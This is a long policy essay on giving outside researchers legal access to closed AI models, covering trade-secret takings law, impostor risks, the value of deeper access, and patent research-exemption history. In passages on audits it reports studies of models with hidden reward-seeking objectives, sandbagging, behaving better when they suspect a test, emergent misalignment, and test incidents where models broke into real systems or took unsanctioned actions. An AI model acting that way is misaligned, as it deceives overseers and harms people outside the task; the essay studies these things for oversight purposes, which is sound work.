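xAI has a more aggressive argument, which relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). In that case the Supreme Court held that California had taken growers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, even for limited periods. The Court treated this as a *per se* taking, meaning that the growers did not have to show how much they had lost. xAI says the right to exclude others is also the essence of a trade secret. Its own case concerns published summaries of training data, but the argument fits a research right rather better, because the law would be letting outsiders in.

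Hattingh, however, knows of no successful *per se* takings claim over trade secrets. In *Cedar Point*, the Court also made an exception for access that the government requires in return for a benefit such as a permit, including many health and safety inspections, and cited *Monsanto* as an example. The exception is less certain to cover a university's research project. It would be easier to invoke if a public office chose the researchers for a safety purpose.

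A developer could also deny that being allowed to sell a model is a government benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that being allowed to sell raisins is not one, and distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous. The government would argue that a model able to break into another company's servers is dangerous too, so *Monsanto* should apply. Musser reports that scholars disagree over whether the government may make companies give up trade secrets in return for a licence.

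In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, because it took their trade secrets without compensation. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute on that ground, and the two judges in the majority disagreed on the reasoning. Supervised study of an AI model differs from the disclosure in that case because the model stays secret.

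Musser's most practical suggestion is to let companies claim compensation through arbitration, as pesticide companies could. That would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Compensation would probably also cost little, because a developer whose secret was not disclosed further would have lost little market value. A state would need to create its own procedure, since the remedy in *Monsanto* was a claim against the federal government.

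### Two cases to watch

xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, points out that the law does not require companies to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes.

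In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even if California wins, the ruling may settle little about research access, because a developer ordered to open its model's internals could describe its secrets far more precisely than xAI did.

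The other case concerns an Oregon law that lets officials publish drug companies' trade secrets when they judge it in the public interest. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that the law was a taking on its face. One judge dissented on free speech but agreed on this point. The industry has asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack protected expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026).

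In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen petitions a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). A ruling for the drug companies could help AI developers resist rules about models they have already built, because governments have regulated AI for far less time than drugs. Such a ruling would threaten a rule announced in advance only if the Court also retreated from its reasoning about Monsanto's later data.

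### Rivals posing as researchers

A competitor could set up a research project, or pay a university to run one, and use it to learn how a better model works. The competitor might not need the weights, because it could copy much of the model's behaviour by training a smaller model on the original's answers, a method Musser calls *distillation*.

There seems to be no public record of a rival posing as a safety researcher, though few outsiders have had access valuable enough to make that worthwhile. Ordinary customers can already try to distill a model, so researcher access would add risk mainly by exposing the model's internals and raw reasoning. Congress faced a similar problem with pesticide safety data. It allowed the EPA to give the data to members of the public, but not to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the data's owner agreed. Employees or contractors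 who leaked secrets faced criminal penalties.

The draft statute already excludes companies and limits access, which would deal with most impostors. It would offer less protection against an honest researcher who joined a rival a year later and remembered what they had seen. A waiting period would help, but it might put off the people best qualified to do the work. Developers already run this risk with their own engineers, so it is a stronger reason to keep access narrow than to refuse it.

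### Time taken from safety work

The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside assessments often take substantial time and resources, particularly when assessors are developing new methods. Repeating a developer's tests properly also requires a lot of computing power. Company staff have to explain the systems, fix the interface and check what information leaves the company, and the people who can do this are often working on safety themselves.

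OpenAI could easily afford the ten engineers needed for the 250 deep projects a year in the earlier example, but taking them from a 50-person team that studies the insides of models would cut that team's capacity by a fifth until the company hired replacements. Providing access to old models would add to the cost, because the company would have to keep them running and keep people who remember how they work.

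Supervision makes this objection stronger, because running a secure room takes far more staff time than mailing a copy of the weights to a university. The cap on places suggested earlier would limit the burden, and it could be lower for small developers. Developers would also benefit from some of the time spent, since the Forum says that repeating tests often reveals subtle but important problems, including errors in the original work. Still, nobody has measured whether outside projects would find more than the staff diverted to supervise them would have found, so a law should start with a small number of places.

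### Bad studies and hostile ones

Outsiders' methods vary in quality, experts are scarce, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The Forum concludes that developers need to select assessors carefully. Developers would lose some control over that selection if every qualified researcher had a right of access, and a frightening but mistaken result could spread faster than its correction.

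Some mistakes would be inevitable. If 250 projects each tested for a danger that did not exist, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 12 would report one by chance. Supervision would not prevent this, because researchers can misread data just as easily in a secure room. The office could require teams to register their main test in advance, and the developer could publish a reply. But other researchers would need access to the same model to settle the disagreement, and at present the developer of a closed model is often the only party able to repeat the study.

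The risk that some researchers will be hostile to a company is a weaker objection to a legal right of access. A hostile researcher may exaggerate problems, but may also check for ones that a friendlier researcher would not. If developers could exclude critics, they would be choosing researchers for favorable results as well as for good methods.

Even an accurate study can be dangerous, for example if it explains exactly how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme that divides results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. A research law needs a similar scheme, with the access office deciding how to classify results. The draft statute lets developers request cuts, but it should also let the office withhold dangerous details on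 its own initiative.

### Matching access to need

Developers can also adapt outside testing to each model, which a fixed rule cannot do. For a model far below a dangerous level of ability, the Forum thinks it may be enough for outsiders to check the company's own tests, perhaps repeating only those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. For a model near or above the threshold, outsiders might apply their own methods, sometimes to a version with less safety training. Reviewers of a test's design are most useful early, while the company can still change it.

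This is a strong argument against a law that gives everyone the same access on the same timetable, but a weaker one against a law that lets a public office decide what access each question requires. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and the draft statute follows much the same principle, but they differ over who decides what is necessary. A developer knows its model better than any official could, but it also has the most to lose from an awkward finding, and it can withdraw the invitations described earlier whenever it wants.

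A legal right of access might also make developers less open with evaluators. An engineer who trusts an invited evaluator may mention an odd result that no law would require anyone to disclose. If outsiders have a legal right of access, the company's lawyers may tell staff to answer only the questions they are legally required to answer. There is little evidence on how often this would happen, but the risk is a reason to keep voluntary evaluations alongside any legal right and to let developers grant more access than the law requires.

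## How much outside findings depend on the depth of access

A legal right to study a model's internals would require developers to give up staff time and some secrecy, so it is worth having only if researchers with deeper access find things that others miss. They sometimes do, but the experiments comparing levels of access are few and small, and in the best-documented recent cases evaluators learned more from a company's private documents and records than from a model's internals.

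### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers showed outside auditors little beyond a model's outputs and some summary documents. Besides the limits of black-box tests described earlier, they warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

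Casper and colleagues call for access to a model's internals and also for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. Outside-the-box access received less attention than access to weights, but it has since produced some of the clearest results.

Charnock and colleagues extended the argument in 2026. They expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. They also expect fewer false positives, because evaluators with more time and context can check an alarming result before reporting it. They propose matching access to the stakes, so AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a model much more capable than the last might need AL3. Their argument is plausible, but much of their evidence on white-box methods comes from open-weight models, because no outside evaluator had yet tried these methods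 on a closed one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit. They work on models of any design, and they measure what the system does in practice, which is what affects the public. A probe that labels answers as lies must still be checked against actual lies. But output tests are a good guide to ordinary behaviour only if the auditors have the version that customers use and the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

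### Two games with planted problems

A good way to compare levels of access is to hide a known problem in a model and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They taught a model about supposed errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

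Four teams investigated a model without knowing about its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered it. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find it.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from only four teams. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The successful teams could also both study the model's activations and search its training data for anything odd, so it is unclear from the game how well they would have done with the weights alone. In a follow-up, the researchers also got clues by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. That takes more control over the prompt than a chat product allows, but no access to the model's internals.

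Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder game later that year, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests to hide their abilities. Another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably with any kind of access. Tests of outputs failed to catch models that imitated a weaker model. Methods that used activations looked more promising but were also unreliable. Training the models on correct answers was the best way to recover hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, which could make them look as if they had been sandbagging.

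For detecting sandbagging, the right to fine-tune a model may be more useful than the right to read its activations, even though the usual scheme ranks reading activations as deeper access. This supports granting access to particular tools, as the draft statute does.

### When the reasoning changes the result

Access to a model's raw reasoning is shallower, but it has already changed how evaluators interpret their results. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

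An evaluator who saw only those figures would probably conclude that the training had improved the models' behavior about thirtyfold. But the researchers could also read the models' raw reasoning, and after the training the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief, the models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, which an evaluator could not have learned from the outputs alone.

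METR had a similar experience with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's measurements might be misleading, which made METR more confident in the measurements.

Raw reasoning helps only while models write down what influences them. Using the probes described at the start, Boppana and colleagues found models that had settled on an answer well before their text showed it. Apollo Research also wants deeper access partly because models can be aware that they are being tested. Activations might reveal this awareness when the text does not, but the Apollo–OpenAI study got its main result without using activations.

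### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. One part argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own, because they probably lack strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and the company would probably limit the harm from some less severe kinds. The last claim depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use the models.

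METR received the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from that document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

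Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The private material mattered most on monitoring, where examples missing from the public version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

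Private evidence weakened one of the supports for Anthropic's conclusion but did not overturn the conclusion. The finding is useful because monitoring will matter more as models become more capable. It came entirely from reading a fuller document. A university team with access to every activation in the model, but not to those examples, could not have reached it.

A second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made the work much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator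 implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that. *Frontier AI Auditing* had warned in January that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened a negative finding. Small differences matter near a threshold, so rounding 1.97 down to "not yet 2" is significant, although it is a mild example of softening and Anthropic had doubts in both directions.

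### Deeper access, with less for others to check

METR reached that judgement during a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

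METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

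Without inside access to Anthropic, METR could have estimated the trend in published benchmark scores, but it could not have interviewed staff or seen how the company used its own models. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to trust its judgement on how it reached them.

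Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion on it. A duty to supply information could have kept that check going. Access to the model would not have replaced it, because the check concerned the company's accounts.

A company can also discover problems while preparing to give outsiders access, before the outsiders have examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else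 as serious. Anthropic's staff might not have gone back to the missed files without METR's request.

Wider access has sometimes made evaluators more confident too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of access had let it set an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

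In one earlier review, by contrast, the evidence from outside the company's report was better than the evidence in it. METR (2026) saw non-public material when it examined the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and still found the company's case inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

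### What people find from the outside

Some serious problems occur often enough that testers can find them without looking inside the model. In the British institute's 2026 tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a team that ran the same test ten times would have had about a 90% chance of seeing such actions at least once. Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the institute, a privilege customers lack, but the institute did not need access to the model's activations.

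Outside researchers have also made important discoveries with ordinary customer access. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, which anyone could pay to use, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, and did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. OpenAI's researchers, who had full access to the model, later helped explain this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by finding patterns in its activations that drove the behaviour.

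This division of labour may be fairly general. To prove that a model can misbehave, a researcher needs one good example, and thousands of people with ordinary accounts are more likely to come across it than a few with deep access. Researchers need more than outputs to explain the behaviour or to argue that a model does not have some hidden flaw. The sandbagging game suggests that even full access may not be enough to rule out such a flaw. Now that OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service, outside researchers may need the company's invitation or a legal right of access to make a similar discovery about its next models.

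### Using open-weight models instead

Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study a model that anyone may download, and the best of these models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models was about twice as long for hacking.

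The process in the draft statute takes longer than three months. The university team in the earlier example would publish about 110 days after it applied, by which time an open-weight model might score as well as the closed one did at the start. To study what models of a certain ability can do, the team could have waited and tested the open model without restrictions.

Two models with equal scores may behave very differently. Betley and colleagues also found their effect in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but at a lower rate than in GPT-4o. An open model may therefore be a good substitute for learning whether a problem exists, but not for measuring how often it occurs in a proprietary model.

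| Question | Can an open-weight model stand in? | Access needed to settle it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Can probes detect lies at all? | Largely, since this tests the method | Activations, to confirm that the method carries over |
| What could a model of this ability do if misused? | Roughly, after a delay of some months | Fine-tuning, or a version without safety training |
| Does the model's written reasoning match its computation? | Partly | Raw reasoning, token probabilities and activations |
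| Did training give this model a hidden objective? | No | Training data, fine-tuning and probably activations |
| Do this product's filters work? | No | The filters themselves, separately from the model |
| Does the company monitor its own use of the model properly? | No | Internal records and interviews |

Research on open-weight models can only partly answer the university team's question. Boppana and colleagues found the same broad pattern in both of the open-weight models they tested, which is some reason to expect it in a closed model too. But their results don't show how large the gap between text and computation would be in a model with different training, which the people who monitor that model need to know.

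Open models also cannot help with dangers that appear first at the frontier. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open model with the same ability that is released in April comes too late to help researchers prevent harm in February. The open model is also dangerous itself, because anyone can download it without the developer's safeguards.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

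Researchers could run a larger version of the auditing games without any developer's permission by planting problems in open-weight models. They would randomly assign teams to four kinds of access: prompting with the model's raw reasoning visible; the same plus fine-tuning and token probabilities; all of that plus activations and gradients; and prompting plus the training data and development records, but no internals. The last group would let researchers measure the value of documents separately from the value of weights, which the 2025 game did not allow.

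Suppose teams with prompts find the problem 40% of the time and teams with activations find it 70% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% threshold, the number of audits at each level would have to be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.4)^2} \approx 39$$

Twenty teams could do this if each audited sixteen models, four at each level of access, with problems planted in half of them. That gives 40 audits of flawed models at each level, and 40 of clean ones to measure false alarms. Each team would work at every level, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. At two days per audit, each team would need 32 days. All the teams would need the same computing power, or the experiment might measure the effect of computing power instead of access.

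Planted problems may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the experiment needs a second part on closed models. OpenAI's November agreements offer an opportunity, since the four assessors Mowshowitz discusses include Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Before opening any private material, each assessor could judge the main risks using public evidence and an ordinary account, and leave its written judgement with a third party. It would leave a second judgement there at the end. A comparison group would spend the same number of weeks on public evidence alone, because extra time can also change a verdict.

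OpenAI would have to agree in advance not to redact the changes. If the assessors with private access rarely changed their minds more than the comparison group did, it would be hard to justify a law that gave deep access to hundreds of researchers. If they often did, and later incidents showed they were right, developers would find it much harder to argue that ordinary accounts and open-weight models are enough.

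## Whether fear of liability stops research: the patent record

Many useful tests of a closed model need only an ordinary account, so a legal threat could prevent a good deal of research by frightening people who already have one. Supporters of a safe harbour believe this is happening, but have no figures for how many researchers hold back. Biologists have faced a similar threat for longer. Since 2002 American universities have had almost no defence when their scientists use a patented invention without permission, and several groups have measured how the scientists responded.

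### How the research defence shrank

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. American patent statutes have no general exception for research, so judges made one. In *Whittemore v. Cutter* (1813), Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could never have intended to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to find out whether it did what the patent described. At the time, "philosophical" covered much of what people now call science. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (2003), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, gives two typical uses of the exception: testing whether a device works as claimed, and repeating a process to observe its effects.

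Later courts narrowed the defence, as Cai recounts in the paper *Madey v. Duke University* (2004). In *Pitcairn v. United States* (1976), a federal agency had tested patented helicopters without a licence. The tests had no commercial purpose, but the court held that they were part of the agency's legitimate business and therefore infringed. In *Roche v. Bolar* (1984), a drug company had experimented on Roche's patented medicine so that it could apply to sell a generic copy. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country, limited the defence to people who experiment "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court kept Story's word "philosophical" but narrowed it to inquiry with close to no practical use.

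None of these defendants was a university. Cai knows of only one reported opinion before 2002 on research at a non-profit institution, but the defendant was a company that sold the Colorado School of Mines spare parts for patented machines. The judge decided in 1935 that the school's laboratory use did not infringe. Universities assumed that noncommercial research was exempt, and the lack of lawsuits against them seemed to confirm it.

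A dispute over a laser laboratory ended that assumption. The physicist John Madey moved from Stanford to Duke University in 1989, bringing equipment covered by two patents he held. Duke removed him as director of the laboratory in 1997, and he resigned. He sued because the university kept using some of the patented equipment. A district court accepted Duke's defence because Madey had not proved that the university was using the equipment commercially.

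In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit overturned that ruling. It held that Duke had the burden of proving the defence, and that its non-profit status did not settle the matter. A use falls outside the defence if it is "in keeping with the alleged infringer's legitimate business, regardless of commercial implications". For a university, that business includes educating students and faculty, raising the institution's status and attracting grants. Nearly every research project seems to do at least one of these.

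The court sent the case back for the lower court to apply the stricter test, so Duke had not been found liable and could still argue that a government licence covered its work. But UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University*, a summary by the UN's trade and development body, concludes that the ruling practically eliminated the exception. The Supreme Court asked for the government's opinion, which the Justice Department gave in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2003. State universities can probably still claim immunity as arms of their states, but Duke cannot because it is private.

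### The exemption for drug approval

Congress had already protected one kind of experiment in the Hatch-Waxman Act, its response to *Roche v. Bolar*. Part of the act lets companies use a patented drug to produce test data for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Merck v. Integra* (2005) settled how early in the research this protection begins. Integra had sued the drug company Merck KGaA and the Scripps Research Institute over early laboratory studies of its patented molecules.

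The Supreme Court held that the statute covers any use "reasonably related" to developing information for the FDA. This includes laboratory tests of compounds that never reach the agency, if the researcher had a reasonable basis for thinking the compound might work and that the results would be appropriate to submit. When the case returned, the Federal Circuit found the Scripps experiments exempt. A biologist who tests a patented molecule as a possible cancer drug is therefore fairly safe from liability, but the statute does not protect a physicist who runs a patented laser.

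The statute protects experiments because a regulator wants the results. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI that protects tests reasonably related to evidence an AI regulator collects. Courts would probably find this rule easier to apply than one protecting "safety research", but it would not cover research into dangers that no regulator had thought to ask about.

### Research on an invention and research with it

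Patent lawyers distinguish research *on* an invention from research *with* it. A biochemist who measures how often the enzyme Taq polymerase makes errors when copying DNA is doing research on it, while a geneticist who uses Taq to copy DNA from a tumour is doing research with it. The biochemist's work is easier to excuse, because inventors have to publish their inventions in return for a patent partly so that others can learn from them. The geneticist is one of Taq's customers, and if all such customers could use a research tool free, its inventor might have nobody left to sell it to.

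Some European laws distinguish between research on an invention and research with it, according to UNCTAD. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked whether the research is meant to yield new knowledge about the invention, regardless of any commercial purpose. British courts allow commercial research on a patented substance if profit is not the main aim. Switzerland permits research both on and with an invention, but expects researchers to compensate the patent owner for research with it. Duke might well have lost under the German test too, if it was using Madey's equipment to study other things. Under the Swiss rule, it could have continued that research and compensated him.

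An AI safe harbour could draw the same line, but many experiments study one model and use another as a tool. Boppana and colleagues, for instance, studied the written reasoning of two models and used another model to judge when that reasoning had reached an answer. A rule limited to research *on* a model would protect such a team from the developers of the models it studied, but not from the developer of the judging model.

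### What scientists told the surveys

After *Madey*, the Association of American Medical Colleges warned that patent owners could "altogether frustrate" further basic advances in critical areas of biomedicine. A year after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Burton, Blailock and Dull (2004) interviewed technology transfer officers at leading universities for *"Madey v. Duke" and University Research* and found little effect so far. One university was receiving more "Madey letters" from patent owners pointing out suspected infringement, but no university reported a strategic change in its research. The interviewers were patent management consultants and did not say how many people they interviewed. Duke administrators told the Duke Chronicle (2004) that they still worried about constraints on research and costly legal battles.

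Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) surveyed scientists for *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research*. In autumn 2004 they mailed a questionnaire to 1,125 biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories, and 414 replied. Most worked on genes or proteins, where patents are common. To reduce memory errors, the questions covered only the previous two years and, where possible, specific events.

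About 1% of the researchers had been delayed more than a month by someone else's patent, and none had stopped a project because of one. Only 5% regularly checked whether patents covered what they needed for their research, including 2% who had started since about the time of *Madey*. Warnings from employers made little difference. Regular checking was reported by 5.9% of those whose institution had told them to respect patents and 4.5% of the others. *Where excludability matters* (2007), the journal version, uses answers from 507 academics and also concludes that patents had little effect on access to knowledge.

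The zero leaves some room for harm. By the rule of thumb used earlier for tests without a failure, no stopped projects among 381 researchers is compatible with a true rate of up to

$$\frac{3}{381} \approx 0.8\%$$

or about one researcher in 127 over two years. A question about stopped projects also misses those that never began. Walsh and colleagues therefore asked about the last major project each scientist had seriously considered and not pursued. Patents on the necessary inputs were an important reason for 3%, compared with 62% who lacked funding and 60% who were too busy.

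Delays were more common among people who knew about a patent. Only 32 of the 381 believed that they had used patented knowledge. Of these, 24 asked the owner for permission and five went ahead without asking. Of the 23 scientists who answered a question about fees, 22 said that nobody had asked for one. Five of the 32 (about one in six) had a delay of more than a month, and four changed their approach. The overall rate of delay was therefore low largely because most scientists didn't know of a relevant patent, although they may be most likely to notice the patents that cause trouble.

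The sample may also slightly underrepresent researchers who have trouble with patents. Excluding people who had retired, died or moved, 40% replied. Public records showed that the academics who did not reply had published somewhat more than those who did and were more likely to hold a patent (21% against 16%).

In earlier interviews, many academics had said that a research exemption protected them. If they ignored patents because they believed this, *Madey* should have made them more careful. *Patents versus patenting* (Lei, Juneja and Wright, 2009) gives reason to doubt that this belief was why they ignored patents. It reports a 2005 survey of agricultural biologists at the University of Arizona and three campuses of the University of California, including Berkeley. A quarter replied, and 85 gave usable answers. Over 80% disagreed that academics could use other people's research tools without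 paying attention to infringement. Yet 77 of the 85 had never checked, in five years, whether a tool they might need was patented.

One scientist said that "even if I broke the law, nothing would happen to me". These scientists thought intellectual property was harming research in their field, but they blamed the agreements universities require before sharing materials. Lei and colleagues concluded there was no reason to keep campaigning for a stronger research exemption.

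Surveys from other countries give similar results. Eisenberg (2008) reviews several of them in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* In one survey of more than 2,000 American scientists, about 1% had abandoned a project because they had trouble acquiring protected technology, compared with 0.1% in a German survey. The two figures are not comparable, because nobody knows how many Germans were invited to take part, so the difference can't be credited to Germany's wider exemption.

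All these studies depend on what scientists remember and admit, but citations record some of what they do. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) cites evidence that citations to a paper fall roughly 10% below the expected number once its authors have a patent on the result. Some researchers may be moving to other subjects, and few would report that as a delayed or abandoned project.

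### The enzyme and the list of names

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes millions of copies of a chosen piece of DNA, and biologists use it almost everywhere. It needs a heat-resistant enzyme, usually Taq. In the early 1990s Roche held the patents and sold Taq through the company Perkin-Elmer. A rival, Promega, had a licence to sell Taq for uses other than PCR and charged less than half as much. Many of its customers used it for PCR anyway, and an executive at a company selling Taq implied to *Science* that researchers were buying the enzyme for that purpose.

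Roche sued Promega in 1992. In 1995 it gave the court a list of 200 university researchers it accused of infringing the patents. It had found them by searching the methods sections of scientific papers, where authors say which brand of enzyme they used. Roche said it had no plans to sue them. The list came seven years before *Madey*, when most academics still thought the law protected them.

The law professor Janet Freilich used the same clues to measure how scientists reacted, in a study presented in the Houston Law Review's *Introduction to the IPIL National Conference 2025*. She searched the full text of papers from 1990 to 2010 for phrases that identify each company's Taq, and found 3,331 papers for Roche and 3,327 for Promega. She sorted these by country and by whether the first author worked at a university or a company.

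Among American academics, mentions of the two brands rose roughly in parallel until 1995. After Roche named the 200, mentions of its enzyme rose sharply while mentions of Promega's grew much more slowly. In 1999 a court held one of Roche's Taq patents unenforceable because of misconduct in obtaining it. Mentions of Roche's enzyme then fell steeply and mentions of Promega's kept rising. An appeal was coming and Roche still had other PCR patents, so scientists seem to have responded more to news of the case than to the law itself.

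Two comparisons make it less likely that this was a coincidence. Companies publish fewer papers, so Freilich searched their patents for the same phrases. Mentions of Roche's Taq in those patents rose in 1992, when Roche sued Promega, and not after 1995. Companies and university researchers apparently each reacted when they felt threatened themselves. Freilich also looked at university papers from 22 countries and territories where Roche had no Taq patent, including China, India and Brazil. Mentions of the two brands followed very similar trends there throughout.

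Freilich acknowledges that some scientists may have kept using Promega's enzyme without naming it, or named the wrong brand. Omitting the name was an obvious precaution, since Roche had found its targets by reading papers. Such omissions could explain the slower growth in mentions of Promega, but not the jump in mentions of Roche, unless many scientists falsely reported using Roche's enzyme.

Changes in the products and their names could also have affected the counts. The search terms for Roche covered newer products such as AmpliTaq Gold, which scientists may have bought because they worked better. Most of the terms also included "Perkin", and the business that sold the enzyme gave up the Perkin-Elmer name in 1999, the year the mentions fell. Either change should have shown up abroad too, so the conclusion depends mainly on the foreign comparison. Freilich compares the trends in charts and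 does not calculate how many scientists switched.

Even if the threat caused the whole shift, it did not necessarily stop any research. The scientists could buy the same enzyme from Roche and continue the same work, though they paid more than twice as much for it, which is a real cost for a university laboratory.

### Vague threats and specific ones

The surveys and the PCR study can both be right, because the scientists faced different threats. Scientists can easily ignore a patent that nobody has mentioned to them. The owner has to discover infringement inside a private laboratory and then pay for a lawsuit that could cost millions of dollars. Cohen and Walsh point out that an owner who wins might get a small royalty and an order to stop research that is already over. Suing a university is also bad publicity. Eisenberg describes this as a "burden of inertia", meaning that high costs protect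 the user when the owner has to act first.

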